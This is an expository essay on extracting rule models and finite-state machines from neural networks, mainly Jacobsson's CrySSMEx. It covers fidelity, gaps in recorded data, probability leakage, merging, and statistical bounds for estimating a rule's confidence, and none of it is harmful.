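# Extracted rule models that estimate their own ignorance, and the use of their confidence in prediction

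## What an extracted model is and what it can fail to know

Rule extraction builds a simple, explicit model that imitates a more complicated system, usually a trained neural network. The extracted model can be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, or a finite state machine, which has a small number of states and rules that determine the next state and the output from the current state and input. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) trace the first method to 1988 in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. Many more followed in the 1990s. Activity then declined, perhaps because interest in neural networks did, and picked up again in recent years as people began to worry about how opaque deep networks are.

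An extracted model imitates an underlying system, such as a network. Someone runs the system on a batch of inputs and logs what it does, and an algorithm builds the model from these logs, called the recorded data. For a network with yes-or-no inputs and two classes, one extracted rule might be "if the first and fifth inputs are on and the second is off, the class is 1."

Extractors differ in how much they use a model's internal workings. Pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents one called TREPAN, which queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies the same idea to classifiers based on the language model BERT, and uses learning theory to estimate how many examples the tree needs.

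Other extractors also read internal states, which matters most for recurrent neural networks. These networks take in a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the internal state, from each step to the next. Henrik Jacobsson's doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), describes a procedure common to the existing methods. The extractor divides the space of internal states into a finite number of regions. Each region becomes one state of the machine, which Jacobsson calls a state element. The extractor then runs the network and records, at each step, the current region, the input, the output and the next region. It writes a transition rule for each recorded move and usually merges redundant states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) still uses this procedure. Its method clusters internal states, keeps the most common transition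 for each cluster and input symbol, and splits clusters whose transitions conflict.

Reading internal states saves a lot of work. Jacobsson found only one extractor for recurrent networks that ignored them, and it needed every string up to a chosen length, which is over a million strings for two symbols and length 20. But grouping internal states into regions can lose information. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a case where merging loses nothing, because two states merge only if the network sends both to the same internal vector whatever symbol comes next. Clustering does not guarantee this, so a single region can hold internal states that diverge at the next input.

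### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often the extracted model agrees with the underlying system. *CORTEX* (2025), a comparison of six rule extractors, computes it as the share of samples on which the rules and the network give the same prediction. Accuracy is agreement with the truth. If the network gets a case wrong, a faithful model gets it wrong too, and Jacobsson thinks it should. He compares a faulty network to a sick patient, whose doctor has little use for an instrument that describes him as he would be if he were healthy.

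An extracted model can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes less well than a model of the same form fitted directly to the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, this linear model scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78.

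Similar accuracy does not establish high fidelity, though people still infer one from the other. If two models with 94% and 95% accuracy never err on the same case, they disagree on 11 cases in 100. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) nevertheless infers high fidelity from similar accuracy figures, up to 94% for the extracted rules and over 95% for the networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this mistake by testing agreement point by point, so a candidate fails if it matches the model's accuracy but is right on different examples.

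Even a proper fidelity figure is an average over the inputs tested. In a second experiment, on house prices, Eshbaugh's linear imitation had a fidelity of about 0.65 across the middle of the income range but 0.289 in the lowest tenth, which the training data excluded. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points, which is all that recorded data alone can establish, from exact equivalence over the whole domain.

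### A stand-in for the system

Extracted models with higher fidelity tend to be larger. *ReasonX* (2026) reports a decision tree with a fidelity of 0.921 to the model it imitates, and adds that deeper trees would do better but have more complex rules. Rules had been extracted mainly for readability, so the usual advice was to give up some fidelity to keep them readable. Jacobsson instead wanted extractors to aim for fidelity, even if the result is too large for anyone to read, because a model can be useful as a stand-in that takes little compute to query.

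One of his examples is a simulation of hot plasma in a fusion reactor, with millions of variables. Nobody comprehends it as a whole, but a researcher can ask whether a certain magnetic field will keep the plasma stable and understand the answer "yes, in 90% of the cases". Another example is a model of earthworms that consists of two numbers, a mean length of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, from measurements of a thousand worms. An angler who needs ten worms longer than 20 cm, and can dig up ten worms a minute, can work out before he starts that about one worm in twenty is long enough, so the job will take about twenty minutes. This estimate assumes that worm lengths follow a normal distribution, and he can't tell from the two numbers whether they do.

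Relying on an extracted model in place of the original system is risky if the model gives no warning of what it fails to capture. Near the end of his thesis, Jacobsson writes that extracted rules should be able to "assess some aspects of their own ignorance". One reason is data collection. He envisages an automated experimenter that finds the weak places in its current model and collects new observations from the underlying system there. The other reason is prediction, since anyone who uses the rules in place of the system needs an estimate of how much confidence each answer deserves. For example, he would like to be able to query an extracted machine for the 20 transitions that the recorded data use least, excluding those that never occur.

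### A small machine with gaps

"Ignorance" in a set of rules is a loose term for a gap between what the rules state and what the recorded data (or the system) would support. Such gaps come in several kinds, which are easier to tell apart with an invented machine. Suppose an extractor has divided a network's internal states into three state elements, A, B and C. The inputs are 0 and 1, and the output is "+" in C and "-" in A and B. The recorded data are 360 short sequences, all starting in A, with 1,000 transitions in total.

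| State element | Input | Next state element (observations) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B (400) | 400 |
| A | 1 | A (240), C (60) | 300 |
| B | 0 | C (200) | 200 |
| B | 1 | A (99) | 99 |
| C | 0 | A (1) | 1 |
| C | 1 | none | 0 |

An extractor that keeps the most common transition produces five rules from this table. They reproduce 940 of the 1,000 recorded transitions, a fidelity of 94%. They also score 100% on what El Mekkaoui and colleagues list as completeness, the share of examples that some rule covers, because every recorded transition starts from a pair that has a rule. The rules have three different defects that these high scores don't show.

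The defect in region A on input 1 is *ambiguity*, because the data show two outcomes and the model has only one rule. All 60 errors occur here. The network may still be deterministic. Jacobsson explains that a region groups many internal states together, so if some of the states in A stay in A on input 1 while others move to C, the network looks random to anyone who sees only the letter A. A probabilistic machine, such as the ones Jacobsson's extractor CrySSMEx builds, would keep both transitions, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

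The transition from C on 0 has *thin support*. The rule "C on 0 goes to A" is based on a single event, while "A on 0 goes to B" is based on 400, but the two rules have the same form, and both have probability 1 in a probabilistic machine. Jacobsson concedes that his machines do not distinguish a transition that occurs once in the data from one that occurs a thousand times.

State C on input 1 is a case of *absence*. No sequence gave the network a 1 while it was in C, so there is no data to make a rule from. Jacobsson calls such a pair a dead transition. It follows from a closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the data is also missing from the model.

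Jacobsson's candidate for "a model of ignorance" is conditional entropy, which measures how widely the next outcome spreads once the state element and input are known. It detects only one of the three, the ambiguity. At A on 1, the entropy of the next state element is 0.72 bits. At C on 0 it is zero, the same as at the well-supported A on 0. It is also zero at C on 1, because his definition does not count dead transitions as uncertain.

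Two further kinds of ignorance cannot be recognised from such a table. The first is a *wrong form of model*. A network that judges whether a string of a's is followed by equally many b's has to keep a running count, but a finite machine can count only up to a fixed limit. The machine may fit the network without conflict on short sequences, but it will fail on longer ones. Jacobsson also discusses a harsher criticism from Kolen, who in 1993 called this kind of extraction "fool's gold" because machines extracted from the same system can belong to entirely different classes of computational model, depending only on how the extractor divides the continuous states. Jacobsson accepts the problem, but replies that extraction works in principle where the network robustly implements a finite machine, and that elsewhere one should ask how well a finite machine approximates the network. This seems a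 fair defence of extraction, but it helps less with confidence estimates, since the counts inside a machine of the wrong form can be large and consistent and still mislead.

The remaining kind is *noise in the system*. Jacobsson's definition excludes it by requiring the underlying system to be fully deterministic and fully observable. But a system that draws its next state at random could also produce the counts of 240 and 60 at A on input 1, so we cannot tell from the counts alone whether the cause is noise or lumping. We would have to return the network to exactly the same internal state several times and repeat the input. Varying outcomes would mean noise, whereas a constant outcome would point to lumping.

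### Which gaps more data can close

Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric, which comes from chance, and epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data will remove. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label to be predicted is in another region, where it equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first region. The uncertainty about that label is one bit, and it stays one bit after a million more observations from the first region, but a single observation from the second region removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data will reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere will reduce.

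C on 1 belongs in the latter part, as long as the source of the sequences never feeds the network a 1 when it is in C. C on 0 is a borderline case. The sequences enter C 260 times and leave it once, so 259 of the 360 end there, and collecting more like them is a very slow way to learn what comes after C. Young also shows that if only a small share of observations falls in the region that matters, collecting data achieves almost nothing until the number of observations is about one divided by that share. Here the share is around one in a thousand, though that is a guess from a single event. Giving C on 0 as much support as B on 1 already has would take roughly 100,000 transitions from the same source. Someone who could start the network in C and feed it a 0 could do it in about a hundred trials.

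More sequences will settle whether the split at A on 1 is 80 to 20, but they won't remove the ambiguity, though dividing A more finely might. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that more samples reduce lack of knowledge, whereas reducing apparent randomness takes more features per sample, which can *increase* lack of knowledge. In the best case, splitting A separates the 240 transitions from the 60. But it also divides the 400 observations of A on 0 between two new state elements, and if all 400 fall in one, the other will have a dead transition that the coarser model didn't have.

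Whether the ambiguity counts as noise therefore depends partly on how far one refines the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model may explain what a simpler one must treat as irreducible randomness. *Position* (2025) describes two schools, one that calls all uncertainty remaining within the chosen class of models irreducible, and one that objects because a better class would reduce it. The second view is more useful for rule extraction, because the extractor chose the state elements and can choose different ones.

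If the model has the wrong form, longer sequences can expose the failure, but fixing it requires a different kind of machine, such as one with a counter. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the theoretical guarantee that data will remove ignorance holds only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the input space and the learner has the capacity to represent the truth. C on 1 violates the coverage condition, and a counting network violates the capacity condition. When the uncertainty comes from noise, more data can only improve the estimate of the odds. If the network's behavior at A on 1 is truly random, the best single rule will still be wrong there one time in five, however much data we collect.

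## Marking what was never observed

Jacobsson designed CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) to handle incomplete recordings. It builds a machine from logs of a network doing its ordinary job, so the machine has gaps for situations that didn't arise during that job.

The most widely used early extraction method, which Giles and colleagues published in the early 1990s, avoids gaps by laying a regular grid over the network's internal states and trying every input from every region it reaches. The finished machine has a rule for every pair of state element and input. But each rule comes from a single internal vector, the first that the search reached in that region, so it has little support. The method also scales badly. For a network of 1,000 nodes, a grid with only two intervals per node has 2 to the power of 1,000 cells. A search would reach only some of them,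 but many of those can be irrelevant too. When Jacobsson tried the method on a toy language, it produced many states that the network never visits when it reads actual strings.

### How CrySSMEx builds a machine

The program starts from recorded steps of the network, each stored with the internal vectors before and after it. The user chooses which steps to include, and might leave out the first few thousand to give the network time to settle.

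The first machine has a single state element, which covers all internal states, so every transition leads back to it. The machine gives only the overall frequencies of the outputs. The program then repeats a cycle of splitting, counting and merging.

To split an ambiguous state element, the program finds the input for which the conditional entropy of the output is highest. If the output is certain for every input, it uses the entropy of the next state element instead. In the small machine with state elements A, B and C, the output in A is always "-", so the program uses the next state element and selects input 1, where the network stayed in A 240 times and moved to C 60 times. It labels each of the 300 internal vectors behind these events with the state element that came next, computes the average vector for each label, and assigns every point in A to the nearer average. If some of the 300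 vectors end up on the wrong side, it splits again until all of them are separated, then joins the pieces that have the same label. The 400 vectors from which the network received a 0 do not affect the split, but each still falls on one side or the other.

Ordinary clustering would group the vectors by distance alone. Frank and Jacobsson (2010) explain in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks* that this works poorly for a network, because a small distance between two internal states can have a large effect on what the network does next, while a large distance may have hardly any.

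After the splits, the program counts the transitions again and turns the counts into probabilities. It then merges state elements that the data do not show to differ. Jacobsson considers merging essential, since a state element can look ambiguous merely because it leads to two others that behave alike, and splitting it would be pointless. Without merging, the number of state elements could explode.

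The cycle ends when the machine is deterministic, which Jacobsson defines as having at most one outcome for each pair of state element and input. A machine can therefore count as deterministic even if many pairs have no outcome. If the cycle takes too long, the user can stop it at any point and keep the latest probabilistic machine. The program makes no random choices, so the same data always give the same result.

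### What it extracted

In one test, Jacobsson used a toy language in which the chunks "ba", "dii" and "guuu" follow one another in random order. He trained a network with two state nodes to predict the next letter, which is possible only for the vowels, and recorded it on 100,000 chunks. CrySSMEx produced a deterministic machine in three iterations. The machine has no rule for the letter "g" in one of its state elements because the network never received a "g" there during the recording, although it would have reacted to one.

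The same machine produces outputs for endless runs of "i" and "u", which the recording doesn't contain either. Each step in such a run appears in the recording, and only the combination is new. Marking missing pairs of state element and input can't detect this kind of novelty.

A harder test used strings of a's followed by equally many b's, up to ten of each. Jacobsson took 100 networks that had learned to predict these strings and recorded each on 200 strings of every length. He extracted a machine with 11 state elements from every network. When he used the regular grid of Giles and colleagues instead, he typically needed at least 40 by 40 cells to match a network's behavior, and the resulting machines had 25 to 70 state elements.

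When this test used only ten strings of each length, the program sometimes got stuck in a loop because its merges undid its splits. It can skip a merge that would lead to such a loop, and it then reaches a deterministic machine, but one with more than 11 state elements. Jacobsson admits that he doesn't fully understand the loops.

The largest network in the thesis had 1,000 state nodes and over a million weights, set at random between -0.01 and 0.01. It received 10,000 random inputs, each a 0 or a 1, and its output was recorded only as a rise, a fall or no change in the output node's activation. The recording took up more than 230 megabytes. In six iterations, CrySSMEx reduced it to a machine with 19 state elements that reproduced every recorded output.

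This result is not very surprising. As Jacobsson points out, the effect of earlier inputs fades quickly in a network with such small weights, so a short window of recent inputs is enough to predict its behavior. When he tried larger random weights, the machines seemed to grow without limit. The task also made it easy for the extractor to avoid gaps, since 19 state elements and two inputs give only 38 pairs to observe, and 10,000 events supply an average of about 260 observations per pair.

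Extraction is much harder for networks that process language. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (2007), Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant of CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word of a sentence from a vocabulary of 30 words, including an end-of-sentence marker. They recorded the network on 200 sentences of the type "boys that see girl like woman". The extracted machine became deterministic after 38 iterations, but by then it was very hard to read.

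These sentences provide about 1,400 transitions. A machine with 47 or more state elements has more pairs of state element and word than that. The sentences also contain none of the ten animal nouns in the vocabulary, so at least a third of all pairs are dead in any machine extracted from them. This selection suited the experiment, which examined how the network treats male and female nouns in unfamiliar roles. But someone who later used the machine in place of the network would get no prediction from it once an animal noun appeared. Frank and Jacobsson list this shortage of data as an open problem for any task with many input symbols.

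### Probability that leaks away

CrySSMEx is designed to handle gaps, so it uses a type of machine that can have them, the substochastic sequential machine. Jacobsson defines this as finite sets of state elements, inputs and outputs, together with a table of probabilities. In the 2007 variant, where the output depends only on the state element (as in the A, B, C machine), the table has two parts. The first contains p(j | i, x), the probability of moving from state element i to state element j on input x, and the second contains p(y | i), the probability of output y in state element i.

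Both come from observed frequencies. If the network never received input x in i, the frequency is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Jacobsson sets it to zero for every j instead. The probabilities for that pair then sum to 0 rather than 1, which is why he calls the machine *sub*stochastic.

When the machine runs, it has no single current state. It keeps a probability q(i) for each state element, and Jacobsson and colleagues give this formula for the new probabilities after input x:

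q′(j) = Σᵢ q(i) · p(j | i, x)

The probability of being in j, q′(j), is the sum over all state elements of the probability of having been there times the probability of moving from there to j. The probability of output y is then Σⱼ q′(j) · p(y | j).

Suppose the A, B, C machine starts in A and receives three 1s. After the first, the probability is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C, a total of 1. At the second, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 stays in A and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 moves from A to C. The 0.2 that was in C is lost, because C has no rule for a 1, so the total falls to 0.8. After the third, A has 0.512 and C has 0.128, a total of 0.64.

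The leaked probability after each step is therefore 0, 0.2 and 0.36. This is the probability, by the machine's figures, that the network has by now made a transition that never appeared in the recorded data. If the machine starts in C and receives a 1, all the probability leaks at once and the remaining probabilities are all zero.

#### Rescaling

Probabilities that sum to less than 1 are awkward to use, so Jacobsson also offers a mode in which the machine divides them by their sum after each input. In the example, this hides the loss completely. After the second 1, A's 0.64 and C's 0.16 are rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2, the same values as after the first, and every further 1 gives the same result. Without rescaling, the total would fall to 0.13 after ten 1s.

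Dividing by the sum is harmful only if the program discards the divisors. Their product, here 1 × 0.8 × 0.8, is the total that would have remained without rescaling, so a program that stores it can report both the rescaled prediction and the leak.

Rescaling assumes that the network was not in C when the 1 arrived. The rescaled answer is correct if the inputs come from the same source as the recorded data and this source never sends a 1 when the network is in C, because a 1 then proves that the network was in A. Jacobsson has something like this in mind when he describes how a machine that starts with its probability spread over many state elements gradually "crystallizes" on a few of them as inputs come in.

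But if a user chooses the inputs freely, a 1 is no evidence of where the network is, and the probability that it was in C is still 0.2. Even with the original source, little evidence supports the assumption in this example. Only one recorded sequence continued after reaching C, and although it continued with a 0, one case can't establish that a 1 never follows.

#### A leak without a cause in the network

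Leaks can also have trivial causes. One of the machines that Jacobsson and colleagues extracted from the language network has a state element with rules only for female nouns. The network seems to have entered this element at the end of a sentence only once, and they conclude that this must have been the last sentence in the recording. The machine therefore has no rule for starting a new sentence from that element, since all the recorded sentences begin with a male noun.

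From another state element, the end-of-sentence marker leads to this dead end with a probability of 0.04, so running the machine from there into a new sentence loses 4% of the probability at the first word. The dead end exists because the recording happened to stop at that point, not because the network has any special difficulty there.

### Gaps that the program overlooks

CrySSMEx selects what to refine by conditional entropy, so it ignores dead transitions, whose entropy is zero. The entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the possible outcomes, with 0 log 0 counted as 0, so probabilities of 0, 0 and 0 for the three next state elements give zero, just as 1, 0 and 0 do.

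Jacobsson chose this measure to find where dividing the internal states more finely would help. Leaving out dead transitions is reasonable for that purpose, because a split separates recorded vectors with different outcomes, and a dead transition has no recorded vectors to separate.

A user may take zero entropy to mean that the machine has no uncertainty left, when the splits may have replaced ambiguity with new dead transitions. An easy way to tell the two cases apart is to check the sum of the three probabilities as well as the entropy. The sum is 1 when the outcome is certain and 0 at a dead transition.

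#### Merging for lack of evidence

Merging is more serious because it can make a gap disappear without any new data. In a complete machine, two states are equivalent if no sequence of inputs will ever make their outputs differ. When transitions are missing, this is often impossible to check, so Jacobsson's program looks for evidence that two state elements differ. It compares their outputs, follows both through every input for which both have a rule, and compares again. If it finds no difference, the two are "not decisively inequivalent" and become candidates for merging.

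To see what can go wrong, imagine that a larger recording has produced two more state elements, D and E, with the same output as C:

| State element | Output | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | + | A | none |
| D | + | none | A |
| E | + | C | none |

Setting E aside for now, C has a rule only for 0 and D only for 1, so the program cannot compare them on any input. It finds no difference and merges them. The merged state element goes to A on both inputs, which fills both gaps. Nobody has observed what the network does when it receives a 1 in C. The rule for that case comes from D, but it now looks like any other rule.

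With E included, the program can tell C and E apart, because on input 0 one leads to an output of "-" and the other to "+". But D still shares no input with either, so it could belong with C or with E. The cautious rule in Jacobsson's thesis merges two state elements only if they have exactly the same list of possible partners. C could go with D, E with D, and D with both, so the lists differ and all three stay separate. Whether C and D merge therefore depends on whether E exists, although E adds no information about either of them. Jacobsson notes this odd side effect in a similar example.

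Jacobsson and colleagues used a looser rule in 2007, which merges state elements linked by a chain of possible partners. Under this rule, C, D and E would merge into one element, even though C and E behave differently in the data. The merged element would be ambiguous on input 0, so the program would have to split it again in the next round.

They warn that the looser rule could collapse the whole machine into one state element. A state element with no outgoing transitions can't be shown to differ from any other, so it would link them all. The algorithm they print should limit the damage, since it first compares the outputs of two state elements. Only those with the same output would then collapse together, though that would still be a problem. They had no such trouble in their own experiments.

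Jacobsson also considered a stricter version, which merges only state elements that have rules for the same inputs and demonstrably behave alike. In preliminary tests he got more interesting results with the permissive version, because dead transitions are so common that the strict one finds little to merge. He suggests a compromise in which the comparison has three possible answers: equivalent, different, or possibly equivalent. Equivalent state elements must merge, and possibly equivalent ones may. For anyone who wants to use the machine's confidence, it would also be worth marking each rule that a state element acquired only by merging with a possibly equivalent one.

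### Other ways to treat a gap

Leaving a gap open is only one option. The following table shows the A, B, C machine's predicted output after three 1s under five treatments of the missing rule for C on 1.

| Treatment | Output "-" | Output "+" | Not assigned to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap open | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Rescale after each input | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Send the probability to a special state | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
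| Bound from below and above | 0.51 to 0.87 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 0 |
| Fill the gap with the average for input 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

#### A special state

Jacobsson considers sending all missing transitions to an added "dead" state element with its own "dead" output. The probabilities would then always sum to 1, and the result would be an ordinary stochastic machine, to which existing theory applies. He decides against it because every other state element stands for a region of the network's internal states, and this one would stand for nothing. That is a fair objection about what the machine means, but adding the state doesn't change the numbers, because the probability in it is exactly the probability that would otherwise leak.

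According to Jacobsson's survey, Schellhammer and colleagues used a special state for another purpose in 1998. They extracted a deterministic machine from a network trained on natural language and sent all missing transitions to a "rescue state", so that the machine could continue and make guesses about inputs it could not otherwise have processed. This did not noticeably reduce its performance. The machine always gives an answer, but if it can return from the rescue state to the ordinary ones, its later answers will look normal even though they depend on a guess, unless the program records that it entered the rescue state.

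A dead state with no way out and a leak both have the opposite fault, because they never recover lost probability, even though the real network may soon be in a familiar state again. The state of the network with 1,000 nodes and tiny weights, for example, depends almost entirely on its latest inputs, so one can work it out a few steps after an unknown transition. A machine that has leaked half its probability by then will still be missing it a thousand steps later. One way round this is to spread the lost probability evenly over all the state elements and let it narrow down again as further inputs arrive. The even spread is a guess, but it soon stops mattering in such a network.

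#### Bounds from below and above

We can calculate bounds on an output's probability instead of choosing one value. The lower bound comes from assuming that the missing transitions never lead to that output, and the upper bound from assuming that they always do. The difference between the bounds is the leaked probability, so a substochastic machine already contains everything needed to compute them.

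The bounds can determine the more likely output despite a gap. After three 1s, the probability of "-" is at least 0.51, so "-" is more likely no matter what the network does in C. After four, the lower bound is 0.41, and the bounds no longer determine which output is more likely. After ten, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.97 and is practically useless. The method's weakness is that, although the bounds involve no guessing, they soon exclude almost nothing on long sequences with many gaps.

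The bounds also account only for the missing rules. The calculation assumes that the network moves from A to C with probability 1/5 on every 1, regardless of earlier inputs. This may be false if A combines internal states that behave differently. For example, the network might always move to C on the second 1 in a row. The true probability could then lie outside the bounds, and the leaked probability would be wrong too.

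#### Filling the gap with a guess

In the recorded data, the network received a 1 in A or B 399 times, and went to A 339 times and to C 60 times. If we assume that it would do the same in C, the missing rule becomes "A with probability 0.85, C with probability 0.15". The machine then has a complete set of rules and loses no probability. This is a considerable advantage with a vocabulary of dozens of words, where many rules are missing and a machine that doesn't fill them in could lose nearly all its probability within a sentence or two.

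The quality of the guess depends on how similar the state elements are. C is the only one with the output "+", so A and B may be a poor guide to it. One of the coarser machines that CrySSMEx produces before the final one might be a better source. Jacobsson proposes running the whole series side by side on the same inputs, because the later machines are more precise but also more brittle than the early ones. He proposes this for noisy systems, but the idea also applies to gaps, since an earlier machine with larger regions may have a rule where the latest has none.

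Like rescaling, the guess doesn't show that anything was missing, and the two give almost identical answers in the table. To avoid this, a program can keep two running totals for each state element, one for probability that has passed only through recorded transitions and one for probability that has passed through at least one guess. After three 1s, it would still predict "-" with probability 0.81, but it would also report that 0.36 of the total depends on a rule with no data.

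## Measuring the evidence behind each rule

A rule based on very few observations is harder to spot than a missing rule, because CrySSMEx turns its counts into probabilities and then discards the counts. Jacobsson calls the infrequent transitions the "weakest links", where a machine is most likely to fail in new situations, and he suggests storing how often the network visited each state element. One whole number per transition would be enough. The counts must then be converted into confidences, which can be done in several ways.

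### A lower bound from the record

In the A, B, C machine, the rules for A on 0 (400 out of 400) and C on 0 (1 out of 1) both have an observed frequency of 1. A more useful number is the lowest true rate that could plausibly have produced such a record. If a rule holds with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others, it holds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

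pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.993 for A on 0 and 0.05 for C on 0. The second bound is rightly almost uninformative, because it rests on a single observation. If the network moved from C to A only one time in twenty, one trial would still have a 5% chance of showing that move. Raising the bound to 0.95 takes 59 observations without an exception, and raising it to 0.99 takes 299.

For a rule with exceptions, which held k times out of n, one looks for the p that gives a 5% chance of k or more successes:

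Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ (n choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Clopper and Pearson introduced this method in 1934. For A on 1, where the most common move occurred 240 times out of 300, it gives 0.76.

The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too high for at most one rule in twenty on average. In a machine with 200 rules, about ten could be worse than their bounds. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold at once, a user can divide the 5% chance of error by the number of rules. With five rules, each is allowed a 1% chance of error. The bound for A on 0 then drops only to 0.989, but the bound for C on 0 drops to 0.01.

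The calculation assumes that observations are independent, but those recorded from a network often aren't. All 360 sequences start in A. Suppose the network always starts from the same internal vector, and 300 of the sequences begin with a 0. A deterministic network then does the same thing 300 times, so the 400 observations of A on 0 contain at most 101 different internal vectors. With n = 101 the bound falls to 0.971. The repeats should be counted when predicting future sequences from the same source, since these will begin in the same way, but not when estimating what the network does across the whole of region A.

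The extractor also uses the same data to help choose the state elements and to count the evidence for each rule. Every rule in a finished deterministic machine therefore has a perfect record by construction. Some of those records are due to luck, which only fresh data can correct for.

### Intervals that do not need a prior guess

A Bayesian would start with a prior belief about the outcomes and update it with the counts. The simplest version adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. With three state elements, the probability that C on 0 leads to A becomes (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 0.5. But if the extractor had cut the internal states into 30 regions, the same single observation would give 2/31, or 0.06. It seems wrong for the evidence for a rule to depend so much on how finely the extractor divided regions that the network never entered from C.

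The statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996 to avoid this. It also adds imaginary observations, s of them in total, but does not decide which outcomes they belong to. If a pair has n observations and nⱼ of them led to state element j, the lowest probability of j comes from giving all s imaginary observations to other outcomes, and the highest from giving them all to j:

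nⱼ/(n + s) ≤ p(j) ≤ (nⱼ + s)/(n + s)

The number of state elements does not appear in the formula. The usual choices for s are 1 and 2, and a larger s means more caution. The table uses s = 2.

| Pair and most common move | Record | 95% lower bound | Imprecise Dirichlet interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 0, to B | 400 of 400 | 0.993 | 0.995 to 1 |
| A on 1, to A | 240 of 300 | 0.76 | 0.795 to 0.801 |
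| B on 0, to C | 200 of 200 | 0.985 | 0.990 to 1 |
| B on 1, to A | 99 of 99 | 0.970 | 0.980 to 1 |
| C on 0, to A | 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 to 1 |
| C on 1, to any | none | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The interval for A on 1 is a range for the probability of the *next* event. It is narrow because its width, s/(n + s), reflects only the freedom in placing the imaginary observations and leaves out sampling variation. If the network's true rate were 0.77, a record of 240 out of 300 would be unremarkable, yet 0.77 lies well outside the interval. The 95% bound is better for giving a range for the long-run rate. The model also shares the assumption that occasions are independent, so it does not correct for repeated starts or for rules fitted to their own data.

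These intervals suit an extracted machine because they fit well with the leaking probabilities of a substochastic machine. At a dead transition the lower end is 0/(0 + 2), so the formula gives the zero that Jacobsson had to set by hand. If the machine runs on the lower ends of the intervals, every pair leaks the share s/(n + s). This share is 0.5% at A on 0, 67% at C on 0 and 100% at C on 1, where the transition is dead because support is at its thinnest, with n = 0.

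Given three 0s in a row, starting from A, the machine moves to B, to C and back to A. The original version assigns this path a probability of 1. Using the lower ends instead gives 0.995 × 0.990 × 0.333 = 0.33, so 0.67 leaks, nearly all of it at the last step. For three 1s, the original version already leaks 0.36 because of the dead transition, and using the lower ends raises the leak only to 0.37.

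### The chance that something new comes next

A simple formula estimates how often the machine will run into a situation it has no rule for, which bounds on single rules don't measure. I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next event is of a kind not yet seen is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events.

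We can see why by removing one event at a time from the recording and checking whether the rest still contains its kind. If not, that event would have been new. In the A, B, C data, if an event's kind is its pair of state element and input, only C on 0 occurs once, so the estimate is 1 in 1,000. Events within a sequence depend on each other, so it is safer to remove whole sequences. One of the 360 sequences contains a pair that no other sequence has, so about 1 in 360 new sequences should contain a new pair. Both estimates are very rough because they rest on a single pair.

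The estimates also assume that future events come from the same source as the recorded ones. Nearly all the recorded sequences that entered C stopped there, so the dead transition at C on 1 hardly matters for them. Suppose someone then uses the machine on long sequences in which 0 and 1 are equally likely. These sequences continue past C, and half of the inputs that arrive there are 1s. If the network goes from C to A on a 1, it spends 19% of its time in C, and more than 9% of all steps use the transition missing from the recording, over ninety times the estimate. The user could not detect this from the recorded data, because both the data and the estimate describe the old source.

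### Leaving out rare states

A learner can also use the counts to choose which rules the model should contain. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) describes a program that learns probabilistic automata from logs, mainly software logs. The program starts with a tree that has a separate state for every distinct beginning of a sequence, then merges states from which sequences seem to continue in the same way.

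One of its tests, Alergia, compares how often each symbol a follows the two states q and q′. It allows the merge if the frequencies S differ by less than a margin that depends on the states' counts C:

|S(q,a) − S(q′,a)| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√C(q) + 1/√C(q′))

At the program's default setting of α = 0.01, the first factor is 1.63. For two states with ten observations each, the margin is 1.03. Two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1, so the states pass the test even if one always continues with an "a" and the other always with a "b". Like CrySSMEx, the test merges states when there is too little evidence to tell them apart.

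FlexFringe therefore has an option to treat rare states as *sinks*. If the recorded sequences reach a state fewer times than a user-set threshold, the program does not consider it for merging. The state can still be merged as a result of other merges, and may gain enough observations that way to stop being a sink. By default, the finished automaton leaves out the remaining sinks and everything that follows them. Jacobsson describes a similar query for his machines, which removes every state element visited ten times or fewer.

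With a threshold of 25, the one event at C on 0 would not produce a rule. Leaving a gap there reflects the evidence more accurately than a rule based on one event, but the threshold is crude. It also removes a rule with a record of 24 out of 24, which has a lower bound of 0.88.

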